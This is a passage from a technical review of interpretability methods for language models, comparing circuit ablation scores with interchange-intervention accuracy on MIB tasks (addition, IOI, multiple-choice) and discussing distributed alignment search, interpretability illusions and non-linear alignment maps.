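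Claims about how much a component contributes require measuring the margin. The negative name mover heads, for example, rarely change the answer, so their contribution would barely show up in accuracy. *MIB* uses squared error instead of IIA for interchange tests on IOI.

The margin also matters if the model samples its next word. In a choice between the two names alone, a model with a margin of 3.56 picks the wrong one about 3% of the time, and a model with a margin of 2.06 does so about 11% of the time. Researchers can confuse the probability of picking the right name with the percentage of prompts on which the right name ranks higher. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports a margin of 2.138 on prompts that repeat both names and takes it to mean that the model predicts the right name about 89% of the time. That figure matches the probability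 of picking the right name at that margin, but with a spread of 1.45, the right name would rank higher on about 93% of prompts.

Predicting which prompts a model will get wrong requires margins on individual prompts, but only their order matters. Senthil Kumar tested whether low circuit margins identify the original model's errors on subject–verb agreement and on continuing repeated sequences. In pairs of one error and one correct answer, the condensed circuit typically had the lower margin on the error 89% of the time, compared with 65% for a frozen circuit of the same size. Multiplying every margin by 0.58 would not change either percentage.

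IOI had too few errors for that test, but Zhang and colleagues collected enough to examine them separately. With averages as replacements, the published circuit recovers 96% of the margin and reproduces 99.5% of the model's correct answers, but only 15% of its errors. This could be because the model's errors have small margins that are easy to flip, so the researchers also compared them with correct answers that had equally small margins. The circuit still reproduced the correct answers more often.

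Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads to add at particular token positions. Adding 63 such combinations raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Errors occurred on less than 1% of those prompts, so average recovery and overall accuracy would not have shown that the original circuit lacked the heads behind most of the errors.

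## A benchmark that scores both ways: addition and IOI

Most of the comparisons so far combine results from separate studies. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) runs both kinds of test on the same models and tasks. One track scores submitted circuits by ablation recovery, and the other scores submitted aligned variables by IIA or a similar measure. The two tracks disagree most on addition in Llama-3.1 8B. The best circuits match the model's margin almost exactly, but the best "carry the one" variable found passes only 54% of interchange tests on average across layers and 65% at the best layer. Much of even that success has little to do with carrying.

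### Recovery at ten circuit sizes

A circuit's recovery depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. To avoid choosing one size, *MIB* ranks the edges by importance, keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and measures normalised recovery at each of ten sizes. The circuit-model distance, or CMD, is the area between the resulting curve and full recovery:

CMD = integral from k = 0 to 1 of | 1 − f(k) | dk

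Here f(k) is the recovery of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges. A CMD of 0 means the circuits match the model's margin at every size. A recovery of 120% raises the CMD as much as a recovery of 80%.

All other edges carry values from a second prompt with a different answer, so this is resample ablation. For addition, the second prompt normally has random numbers. If the original is "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" and the second is "The sum of 42 and 29 is:", the margin is the logit of 91 minus the logit of 71. The empty circuit gives 71 the higher logit, and a good circuit makes the logit of 91 higher again.

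The best methods, which estimate each edge's effect from gradients, reach a CMD of 0.00 on addition in Llama-3.1. Random circuits score 0.75, so choosing the right edges clearly matters. A method would also score 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing with up to half the edges, and recovery then rose linearly to 100% with all of them.

However, CMD gives little weight to small circuits. It measures area over the plain proportion of edges, so the four sizes up to 1% make up only 1.4% of the area. If CMD rounds to 0.00, the circuit with 2% of the edges must be within 25 percentage points of full recovery, but the circuit with 0.2% could recover nothing. The score therefore shows that a small part of Llama-3.1 can restore the margin, but not how small that part can be.

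### Searching for the carry

The other track tests the addition method that children learn at school. The causal model adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if their sum is 10 or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base has a carry and the source doesn't, so replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the base's answer from 42 to 32.

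The benchmark tests for the carry in the residual stream at every layer, both at the second number and at the last token of the prompt. It compares several ways of choosing what to swap, including whole-state patching and DAS with a 16-dimensional subspace. It uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so ordinary arithmetic mistakes don't explain the failed tests.

Half of the pairs have random sources, as in the example above. The other half, called carry pairs, keep the tens digits the same but change whether there is a carry. In one carry pair, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. The base's answer is 92, and removing the carry gives 82. But 82 is also the source's answer, because both sums end in 2. A swap could therefore pass by moving the whole answer from the source run to the base run.

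If all the carry pairs work like this one, we can estimate the scores for different kinds of site. With random sources, the carry stays the same about half the time, so a swap that does nothing passes about half of those tests.

| What the swapped part holds | Carry pairs | Random pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| The whole answer | 100% | About 1% | About 50% |
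| The tens digit of the answer | 100% | About 10% | About 55% |
| The carry | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The real scores are close to those in the middle rows. Whole-state patching averages 35% across layers and reaches 45% at its best layer. DAS averages 54% and reaches 65%. The results for carry pairs alone look much better and seem to show the carry at the last token in the middle layers, but the benchmark's creators think this is probably the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in those pairs. They describe the result with random sources as "a total failure".

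The 65% therefore doesn't mean that Llama-3.1 uses a carry about two-thirds of the time. If DAS passed every carry pair at its best layer, a 65% average would mean it passed only 30% of the random pairs, which is worse than changing nothing. Moderate success on both kinds could give the same average, so the separate scores matter more.

Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, scores 31% with DAS and 29% with whole-state patching, close to the 25% for an irrelevant site. The benchmark's creators suspect that the two models differ because a number such as 64 is one token in Llama-3.1 but is split into digits in Gemma-2. They did not score circuits for addition in Gemma-2, so the two kinds of score can be compared directly only in Llama-3.1.

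### Why the circuit works and the carry fails

Part of the gap comes from which answers the recovery test compares. For 27 + 64, it compares the correct answer, 91, with 71, but adding without the carry gives 81. A circuit that lost the carry could still score 91 above 71 by the full margin, even if it ranked 81 above both. *MIB* also includes second prompts that change only the carry, such as 21 + 60, for which the margin would compare 91 with 81, but its main circuit scores use second prompts with random numbers. Measuring recovery on the carry prompts would show whether the circuits contain whatever Llama-3.1 uses to get the tens digit right.

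The simplest explanation for the failed search is that the model adds in some other way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) reached that conclusion for several language models. It found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the logits of answers that fit it. Together, these neurons single out the right answer, although none of them carries out the school method.

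Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models, including Llama-3.1 8B, and proposed a different mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also from 2025. They found that the models represent a number partly as a set of angles, like the hands of a clock. On a dial that repeats every 10, adding the angles for 7 and 4 gives the angle for 1, which is the correct last digit. Other dials turn more slowly and track the size of the number. A model that adds this way gets the right tens digit without storing a carry.

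Under either account, a circuit could recover the whole margin while every search for a carry failed. A model may use several methods at once, so neither account rules out a carry somewhere in the network.

Another possibility is that the carry exists but DAS cannot isolate it. DAS looks for a flat subspace, but a network might store a variable in a curved or layered form. The benchmark paper raises this possibility and invites others to try more flexible methods.

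One team did so in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The team submitted two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the learned features through a tanh function, which squashes large values. The other adds a small neural network during training. Both were considerably better than DAS at isolating facts about cities in Llama-3.1. For a city's country, for example, average IIA rose from 58% to 70%.

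The simpler extension did not help with the carry. It averaged 53% and reached 65% at its best layer, almost the same as DAS. This result is some evidence against a non-linear carry, because the extension had helped elsewhere. But its tanh function allows only a limited kind of curvature, and the team did not submit the more flexible version for addition.

Arad and colleagues warn that more flexible methods, if expressive enough, can learn to compute a variable that the model does not contain. The carry is easy to compute from the two numbers, so a powerful method might pass the tests by computing the carry itself. Passing therefore can't confirm that the model contains a carry without further controls, while a weaker non-linear method could fail even if the model does contain one.

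The researchers may also have searched in the wrong place, since they did not test the tokens between the second number and the end of the prompt, such as "is" in "The sum of 27 and 64 is:". The model could also compute and use the carry inside a single MLP without writing it to the residual stream, or keep copies at two tokens, so that swapping one leaves the other in place. The researchers also did not tune the training settings exhaustively.

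Neither study tested these possibilities, so they are harder to dismiss than a simple non-linear carry. But the search covered the last token, where the model must assemble its answer, at every layer. Given that coverage and the independent evidence for other methods of addition, the most likely explanation is that the model doesn't use a carry.

### Multiple-choice questions, where both scores are high

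The circuits and the variables both do well on one task in the same benchmark. Each question in this task contains its own answer, as in "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?", and is followed by four colours labelled A to D. The causal model finds the position of the right colour, then looks up the letter at that position.

The interchange tests can separate these two steps. Suppose the correct choice is pink in both prompts. The base lists gray, black, white and pink as choices A to D, so its answer is D. The source labels its choices E, Z, F and L and puts pink third, so its answer is F. Swapping in the source's position variable should make the model output C, the third letter in the base, while swapping in the source's answer letter should make it output F.

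This avoids the problem with the carry pairs. A site that holds nothing relevant leaves the answer at D, and a site that holds the answer letter changes it to F, so neither passes the test for position. The benchmark also includes easier pairs that change only the position or only the letters. Averaged over all three kinds of pairs, either site would score 33% on the position variable.

The table shows results for the position variable, with the carry for comparison. "Mean" is the average across layers.

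| Task and model | Best CMD | Whole-state IIA, mean (best layer) | DAS IIA, mean (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Llama-3.1 (carry) | 0.00 | 35% (45%) | 54% (65%) |
| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 46% (68%) | 77% (91%) |
| Colour questions, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 44% (77%) | 77% (93%) |
| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 0.05 | 49% (99%) | 78% (100%) |
| Science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 47% (72%) | 74% (84%) |
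| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 43% (74%) | 76% (88%) |

The circuits for multiple-choice questions match the models slightly less closely than the addition circuits do, but the variable is much easier to find. Among the tasks, addition would rank first by recovery and last by IIA.

In Qwen-2.5, the smallest of the three models, whole-state patching passes 99% of the tests at its best layer. At that layer the model holds the position of the answer and little else that affects the result, so the score does not depend on a learned subspace. In the other two models, DAS beats whole-state patching by 16 to 23 percentage points on the colour questions. The evidence there depends more on the subspace DAS learns, and DAS can then overstate a variable's role.

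The answer letter scores even higher, with a DAS average of 86% to 95% on the colour questions. Whole-state patching also reaches 99% or 100% at its best layer, but that result is guaranteed because the last layer at the last token contains the finished answer, whatever algorithm produced it. The two-step account therefore has to be tested on the position variable.

DAS failed to find a carry variable for addition in Llama-3.1, but it found the position variable in the same model with a subspace of the same size, 16 dimensions, and only about 300 training pairs instead of about 30,000. DAS can therefore find an intermediate variable in Llama-3.1 when the causal model is roughly right. The colour test set has only 50 questions, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, but the gap between the position variable and the carry is much larger.

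### Squared errors for the two IOI signals

On IOI in GPT-2 small, several methods find circuits with a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03. These circuits keep the edges with the largest effects in either direction, so they can include edges that lower the right answer's margin. Keeping the edges that raise the margin most instead gives the best method an average recovery of 230% across the ten circuit sizes. A CMD near zero therefore requires some components that lower the margin, as the negative name mover heads do.

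The benchmark's other track uses the four S-inhibition heads and a causal model with separate position and token variables. It does not score these variables by IIA because the causal model outputs a margin instead of a name. The margin is a weighted sum of the two signals, and two margins will almost never be exactly equal. Scoring only the chosen name would make a comparison possible, but it would miss most of the token signal, which rarely changes the answer by itself.

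The score is instead the squared difference between the predicted margin and the network's margin after the swap, averaged over pairs. Lower is better.

| Method | Position | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

When each variable is aligned with whole heads, the best alignment assigns the position variable to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token variable to head 8.10. DAS improves on this alignment for both variables, particularly the token variable.

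Taking square roots puts the DAS errors on the same scale as the margin and gives typical errors of about 1.48 for position and 1.44 for token. These are roughly 40% of the average margin of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, which seems poor for variables in a task whose circuits have a CMD of 0.02.

But much of this error would remain whatever subspace was chosen, because the causal model predicts the same margin for every prompt with the same combination of signals, regardless of the names and template, while the network's margin varies from prompt to prompt. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1.45, as Wang and colleagues' accuracy figure implies, even a perfect alignment would have an average squared error of about 2.10. If the standard deviation is 1.1, as Variengien estimates, that error would be about 1.2.

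The errors also look small compared with those from a swap that has no effect. The sources reverse the position signal, the token signal or both, so each signal is reversed in two-thirds of the pairs if the three kinds are equally common. In those pairs, a swap with no effect would miss the whole change, which is twice the signal's contribution (2.31 for position, 0.99 for token). Averaged over all pairs, and with the ordinary variation between prompts added, the squared error would be about 16 for position and 5 for token.

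By that estimate, DAS removes nearly all the avoidable error for position and most of it for token. The benchmark uses weights fitted to its own prompts, so the exact figures would differ, but the comparison supports its conclusion that the two signals can be separated. IOI is therefore a much weaker case of disagreement than addition, because the circuits do well and the variables probably do too, although the scale used for the variables makes their results look bad.

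The result also supports the idea that some of Senthil Kumar's interchange tests on the same heads failed because the causal model had only one variable. Nobody submitted a variable for IOI in the 2025 competition, so there is no later result to compare with DAS.

### Causal models that hold for some inputs

An intermediate IIA may also mean that a causal model is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger assign different simple causal models to different inputs and leave some inputs unexplained. In versions of GPT-2 small trained on two toy tasks, they found a trade-off between the share of inputs explained and the IIA on those inputs.

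*Bucketing the Good Apples* presents a way to find such inputs automatically. The researcher takes prompts that the model answers correctly, tests every pair in both directions, and joins two prompts in a graph if both swaps give the predicted answer. The researcher then searches the graph for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. A classifier is trained to predict which bucket a new prompt belongs to, which tests whether the grouping extends beyond the original sample.

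A toy logic task shows how a bucket can reveal a missing variable. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to compute "(p and q) or r", where each part is true half the time. They then aligned the final answer with an early site, where DAS reached an IIA of about 78%. Nearly all the prompts in the main bucket had "p and q" false, so the answer depended only on r. The site apparently held r rather than the final answer. A site that held exactly r would pass about 81% of the tests, close to the observed 78%.

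The researchers added "p and q" to the causal model as a variable and repeated the search, which separated p as well. They concluded that the network computes "(p and q) or r" in that order, rather than "(p or r) and (q or r)". The two formulas always give the same answer, so the researchers could not have distinguished them by accuracy alone.

The method also works on a model not trained for the purpose. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?". In the causal model, the network finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there. Whole-state patching at layer 15 supported this for statements near the beginning or end of the list, but much less for those in the middle. Only 24% of all pairs passed in both directions.

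The bucketing procedure recovered this division without any information about position. A simple rule based on its result, which kept the first three statements and the last one, gave an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used features of the model's activations reached 98%. Since Gemma-2 answered more than 98% of questions correctly, it must have another way to find the names in the middle. An average IIA would have hidden both the success at the ends and the need for a second mechanism.

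A high score within a bucket can still be misleading. In Llama-3.1, the same study tried to isolate the language spoken in a city and got an IIA of only 14.3%. It then found buckets with an IIA of about 98%, made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so such pairs are not impactful. The researchers interpret the buckets as a sign that the subspace has collapsed into a few language clusters. To support a causal model, a bucket needs enough impactful pairs as well as a high IIA.

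Even that would not be enough for addition. A bucket of sums whose addends have the same tens digits and whose answers have the same last digit, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, would contain many impactful pairs. But a site that held only the answer's tens digit would pass them all, so it would appear to hold the carry. Distinguishing the carry from the answer's tens digit requires sources whose addends have different tens digits, and the search in Llama-3.1 failed on those pairs.

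## Learned directions that pass interchange tests where whole-state patching does little

DAS failed to find a carry in Llama-3.1, but it can also produce false positives. Because it trains on the interchange test itself, it can find a direction that changes the output when swapped, even at a site the model hardly uses. In one layer of GPT-2 small, swapping a learned direction lowers the IOI margin by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's whole activation, which includes that direction, raises it by 8%.

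### How distributed alignment search works

If a site holds several variables, whole-state patching replaces all of them at once. Swapping individual neurons replaces only part of a variable that the network spreads over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead searches for one or more directions in activation space, each of which can combine many neurons.

1. The researcher chooses a variable of the causal model, a site in the network, and the number of directions that will hold the variable.
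2. Training starts from random directions at right angles to each other.
3. For each pair of prompts, the program changes the base activation to match the source along the chosen directions and leaves the rest as it was.
4. The network continues from the altered activation, and a loss function compares its output with the causal model's prediction.
5. Gradient descent rotates the directions to reduce the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed.
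6. The researcher measures IIA on new pairs.

With a single direction d of length 1, a base activation b and a source activation s, the altered activation is

new activation = b + [ d · (s − b) ] d

The dot product is the distance between the two activations along d, and the base activation moves by that distance. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the predicted answer becomes more probable. The loss does not depend on whether the network uses d on ordinary prompts.

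### A learned direction in an unused layer

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used DAS to look for the position signal in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction at each of two sites, both at the last token between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. One site was the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task. The other was the residual stream after layer 8.

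The two prompts in each test pair differed only in name order, which reverses the position signal but leaves "Mary" as the right answer. A successful swap should therefore make the model answer "John". The test prompts used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in training.

| What they swapped | Fall in margin | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
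| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part of it that does not | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The part of it that they do not | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model favours "John" on average. The learned MLP direction causes a fall of only 46.7%, and its interchange accuracy is near zero. Makelov and colleagues still considered the effect significant, because several components often carry the same signal, and three with effects of this size would together change the answer. On a margin of 3.5, the fall reduces the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. That is a large effect for a layer whose full swap slightly helps the right answer.

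With 100 directions instead of one, the figures rose to 62% and 13% for the MLP and to 190% and 89% for the residual stream.

### The dormant pathway

A small network from the same paper shows how a part of a layer can have an effect that the whole layer lacks. The network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

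Suppose x is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Swap | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units, completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, along (1, 1, 0) only | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second units, along (1, −1, 0) only | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The two activations differ by 4 in the first unit and are equal in the second. A swap along the diagonal (1, 1, 0) turns that difference into a change of 2 in each unit. Only the change in the second unit affects the output, adding 4 to it. The diagonal swap therefore gives the source's answer through a unit that carries no signal on any real input. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant, and they call the apparent success of the diagonal swap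 an interpretability illusion.

In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. Some of them still vary with the position signal, because the MLP reads that signal from the residual stream. The learned direction combined a disconnected part of length 0.65 with a part of length 0.75 that affects the output. The theory predicts nearly equal lengths because an equal mix has the largest effect. Patching along the full direction lowered the margin by 46.7%. Removing the disconnected part reduced that drop to 13.5%, even though that part has no effect by itself.

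The strongest evidence comes from an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in this MLP and added the change that direction produced to the real layer's output. This reduced the margin even more than the original direction did. The effect therefore depends on the layer's position between the two groups of heads and does not require the layer to have learned anything about IOI.

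The MLP could instead contain two real signals that cancel. This happens in the small network, where swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers the output by 4 and exactly cancels the effect of the other diagonal. Makelov and colleagues could not rule this out for the MLP, but they thought it unlikely because the same reasoning would put such a pair in almost every MLP between two heads that communicate. The result with random weights makes it harder to believe that the model learned cancelling signals.

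### The direction they validated

The learned direction in the residual stream passed several further tests. Without any interchange training, Makelov and colleagues calculated the residual-stream direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Swapping the calculated direction lowered the margin by 111.5% and had an interchange accuracy of 45.1%.

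Most of the learned direction also lies in the part of the residual stream that the name movers read, and removing the rest made little difference. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, as expected from the published circuit. The choice of site reduces the risk of a dormant pathway because every earlier contribution at the last token passes through the residual stream there, whereas information can bypass an MLP. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking any direction it finds by other means.

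### The reply: a failed search or an illusion?

The group that developed DAS responded within two months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They rejected the word "illusion" and saw the effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also argued that the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction, can reject a good direction.

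Their example is the third unit in the small network, which carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a direction that carries the signal appears to fail.

However, the 1.8 depends on leaving that vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they expected to strengthen their case, but swapping along the rescaled direction gives exactly 5. Swapping along the misleading diagonal, also rescaled to length 1, gives 5 too, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in this network. This is a problem for the test, but not the one raised in the reply. The evidence from GPT-2 small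 has to be judged separately.

Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged a related difficulty, that rotating the axes used to describe the small network's hidden layer makes the diagonal the unit that carries the signal. They argued that a similar change in GPT-2 small would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, and that researchers have good reasons to treat these as separate components.

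The reply's argument about the score is stronger. Wu and colleagues read an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since the model gets about 91.6% of the prompts right. They also object that the margin can fall by half with no change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the margin in that example is close to zero from the start, whereas the IOI margin is larger.

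Their own experiments gave similar figures. DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 but 4% in the MLP. The attention output of layer 8 reached 48%, though no single head in that layer scored above zero. The two groups therefore agree on what happens in GPT-2 small. IIA correctly gives no support to the MLP direction, but its threshold would also hide a real effect of the same size.

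The other case in the original paper had high scores. In the larger GPT-2 XL, DAS found MLP directions that changed factual answers, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the choice between the two answers. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. It only has to make the model return the source's answer, which is a trivial causal model. This limits what the high scores show about stored facts, and it also confirms that a swap can succeed without locating the information it appears to change.

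### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

A more general account comes from Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They measure the output by the logit of the source's answer minus that of the base's answer. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. They take this gradient halfway between the two activations. If the score changes in proportion to the activation, then

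effect of the whole swap = w · Δ

effect of swapping along d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The second formula follows from the swap itself. The activation moves a distance of d · Δ along d, and each unit of movement changes the score by w · d. Now take a full set of directions d₁, d₂, … at right angles to each other. The difference Δ is the sum of its components along them, so

sum over j of (w · dⱼ)(dⱼ · Δ) = w · Δ

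The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. The sum is exact in the small network, where the two diagonals add 4 and −4 to the output and swapping both units completely adds nothing. In a real model it holds to first order, which ignores curvature in the model's response. Averaging over pairs of prompts does not change the result.

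The largest possible effect of one direction depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. For a single pair, the best direction lies halfway between them, and when θ is below 90° its effect relative to the whole swap is

largest effect / whole effect = ½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

At 60°, swapping along the best direction has 1.5 times the effect of swapping the whole activation, and at 80° it has about 3.4 times the effect. At 90°, the purest case of a dormant pathway, swapping the whole activation does nothing, but swapping along the best direction still has an effect.

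So patching a learned direction can do better on an interchange test than patching the whole activation, even if the direction doesn't isolate the variable more cleanly. The direction only has to combine a component that differs between the prompts with one that affects the output, and a loss that rewards a larger effect will favour such directions.

### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks, including versions of IOI, in 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's output at the last token. Everything that affects the prediction passes through this activation, so swapping all of it has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. They then trained one DAS direction with different losses, using the same starting points for each.

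| Method | Median effect relative to the whole swap | Median IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS with cross-entropy | 1.64–3.00 | 96–100% |
| DAS with squared error aimed at the whole effect | Typically within 3% of it | 86–94% |
| Whole-state patching | 1 | 93–97% |

The ranges cover the medians for individual models. When trained with cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Training it to match the effect of the whole swap removed most of this excess, even with the same network, site and starting directions, so the excess comes largely from the objective.

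A version of IOI with 20 possible names is an exception. No single direction exceeded the whole-state swap in any model, but DAS exceeded it in every case with 16 or more directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the excess arises because the whole swap also transfers a second feature that works against the variable of interest, which DAS would be right to leave out. They used subject–verb agreement, where the benchmark's pairs change both the subject noun and its number. When they changed only the number, the excess was almost the same.

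Earlier layers showed the same pattern. In the six smallest models, cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded whole-state patching in 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. In one sentiment task, patching the whole activation at the verb produced 9% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while patching only the learned direction produced 86%.

Part of the excess in these layers involves attention, because patching a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the altered token than whole-state patching does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention patterns fixed, 58% of the total excess disappeared, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect.

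When DAS was trained with a squared error to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt, it still produced too large an effect at most of these sites, because one site normally supplies only part of that effect. Training it to match the measured effect of swapping the site's whole activation brought its effect close to the measured one.

### How IIA can hide the excess

If patching the whole state already changes every answer, a direction with three times the effect gets the same IIA of 100%. Cross-entropy DAS had too large an effect at the last layer in 1,103 cases. Its accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in 555 of them, and both were 100% in another 317.

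Swapping the whole state in earlier layers often leaves the answer unchanged, so there is more room for accuracy to differ. Accuracy was significantly higher for DAS at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess.

IIA can favour the wrong direction. The squared-error directions match the whole effect much more closely than the cross-entropy directions, but they have lower IIA. A direction with the right average effect will probably fall short of the threshold on some pairs, while one with an inflated effect has more margin. Researchers who choose between methods by IIA alone therefore favour methods that inflate the effect.

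The same comparison changes how to interpret the IOI results in GPT-2 small. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the validated residual direction, at 140.7%, also exceeds the whole residual stream, at 123.6%. To first order, the rest of the activation must be pushing the margin back by about 17 percentage points in the residual stream and about 55 in the MLP. The direction calculated from the name movers' attention, without training on the swap's effect, reaches 111.5%, which is below the figure for the whole residual stream.

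The residual direction's agreement with the heads that write and read the signal is still evidence about what the direction represents. The comparison with whole-state patching concerns the size of its effect, so a direction can represent the right variable and still have an inflated score.

### A check to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Since some sites matter only in combination, also measure how much the site adds when swapped together with another region of the same layer, and use the larger effect.
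2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the swap with attention held fixed. The whole check needs at most five altered model runs per test pair. At the verb in the sentiment example, the ratio was 8.5, and holding attention fixed removed 89% of the learned effect. At the adjective in layer 8, the ratio was 0.97, so the learned direction did no more than the whole activation.

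The check suits tasks in which a successful swap should produce the source prompt's own answer. It is harder to apply to variables such as the carry in addition or the position of a multiple-choice answer, because patching the whole activation may transfer the source's finished answer when the causal model predicts something else. DAS can then legitimately beat whole-state patching by transferring the variable without the finished answer. Whole-state patching can still show that the site has no effect at all, but a ratio above one is no longer enough alone to indicate inflation.

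### Perfect scores in untrained models

All the directions so far are linear because DAS can only rotate the activation space before it swaps coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction by replacing the rotation with an alignment map, which can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Their method applies the map, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and reverses the map to get an activation the network can use.

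They proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network perfectly on interchange tests if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
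- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. Each activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can calculate the variable's value, place it in one coordinate, and keep the remaining information in the others. After the swap, the map only has to convert the result into an activation that produces the predicted answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. A perfect IIA then shows that activations can be used to recover the input and control the output, which is true of almost any network.

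Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice by running IOI on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their causal model had one variable, which recorded whether the name before the gap was the first or second of the two names introduced. They intervened at the middle layer and compared linear maps with reversible neural networks of up to eight layers.

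With the more flexible maps, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network already gives the right answers. In the 410-million-parameter model, the eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training.

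These random models would not score as well on ablation recovery, because the full model has no reliable margin for a circuit to recover and an ablation test does not train a function that could supply one. Their perfect IIA comes from the map and the network together.

The maps did not learn a general rule for IOI either. IIA was low when the test prompts used names absent from training. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. They suggest that generalisation should be central to such tests.

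### Which maps to allow

A natural response is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher score. Arad and colleagues raised the same concern about the more flexible methods in the benchmark competition.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations between the two. In one of their examples, a rotation is enough to translate between the algorithm and a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language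 model, though there are examples in smaller networks.

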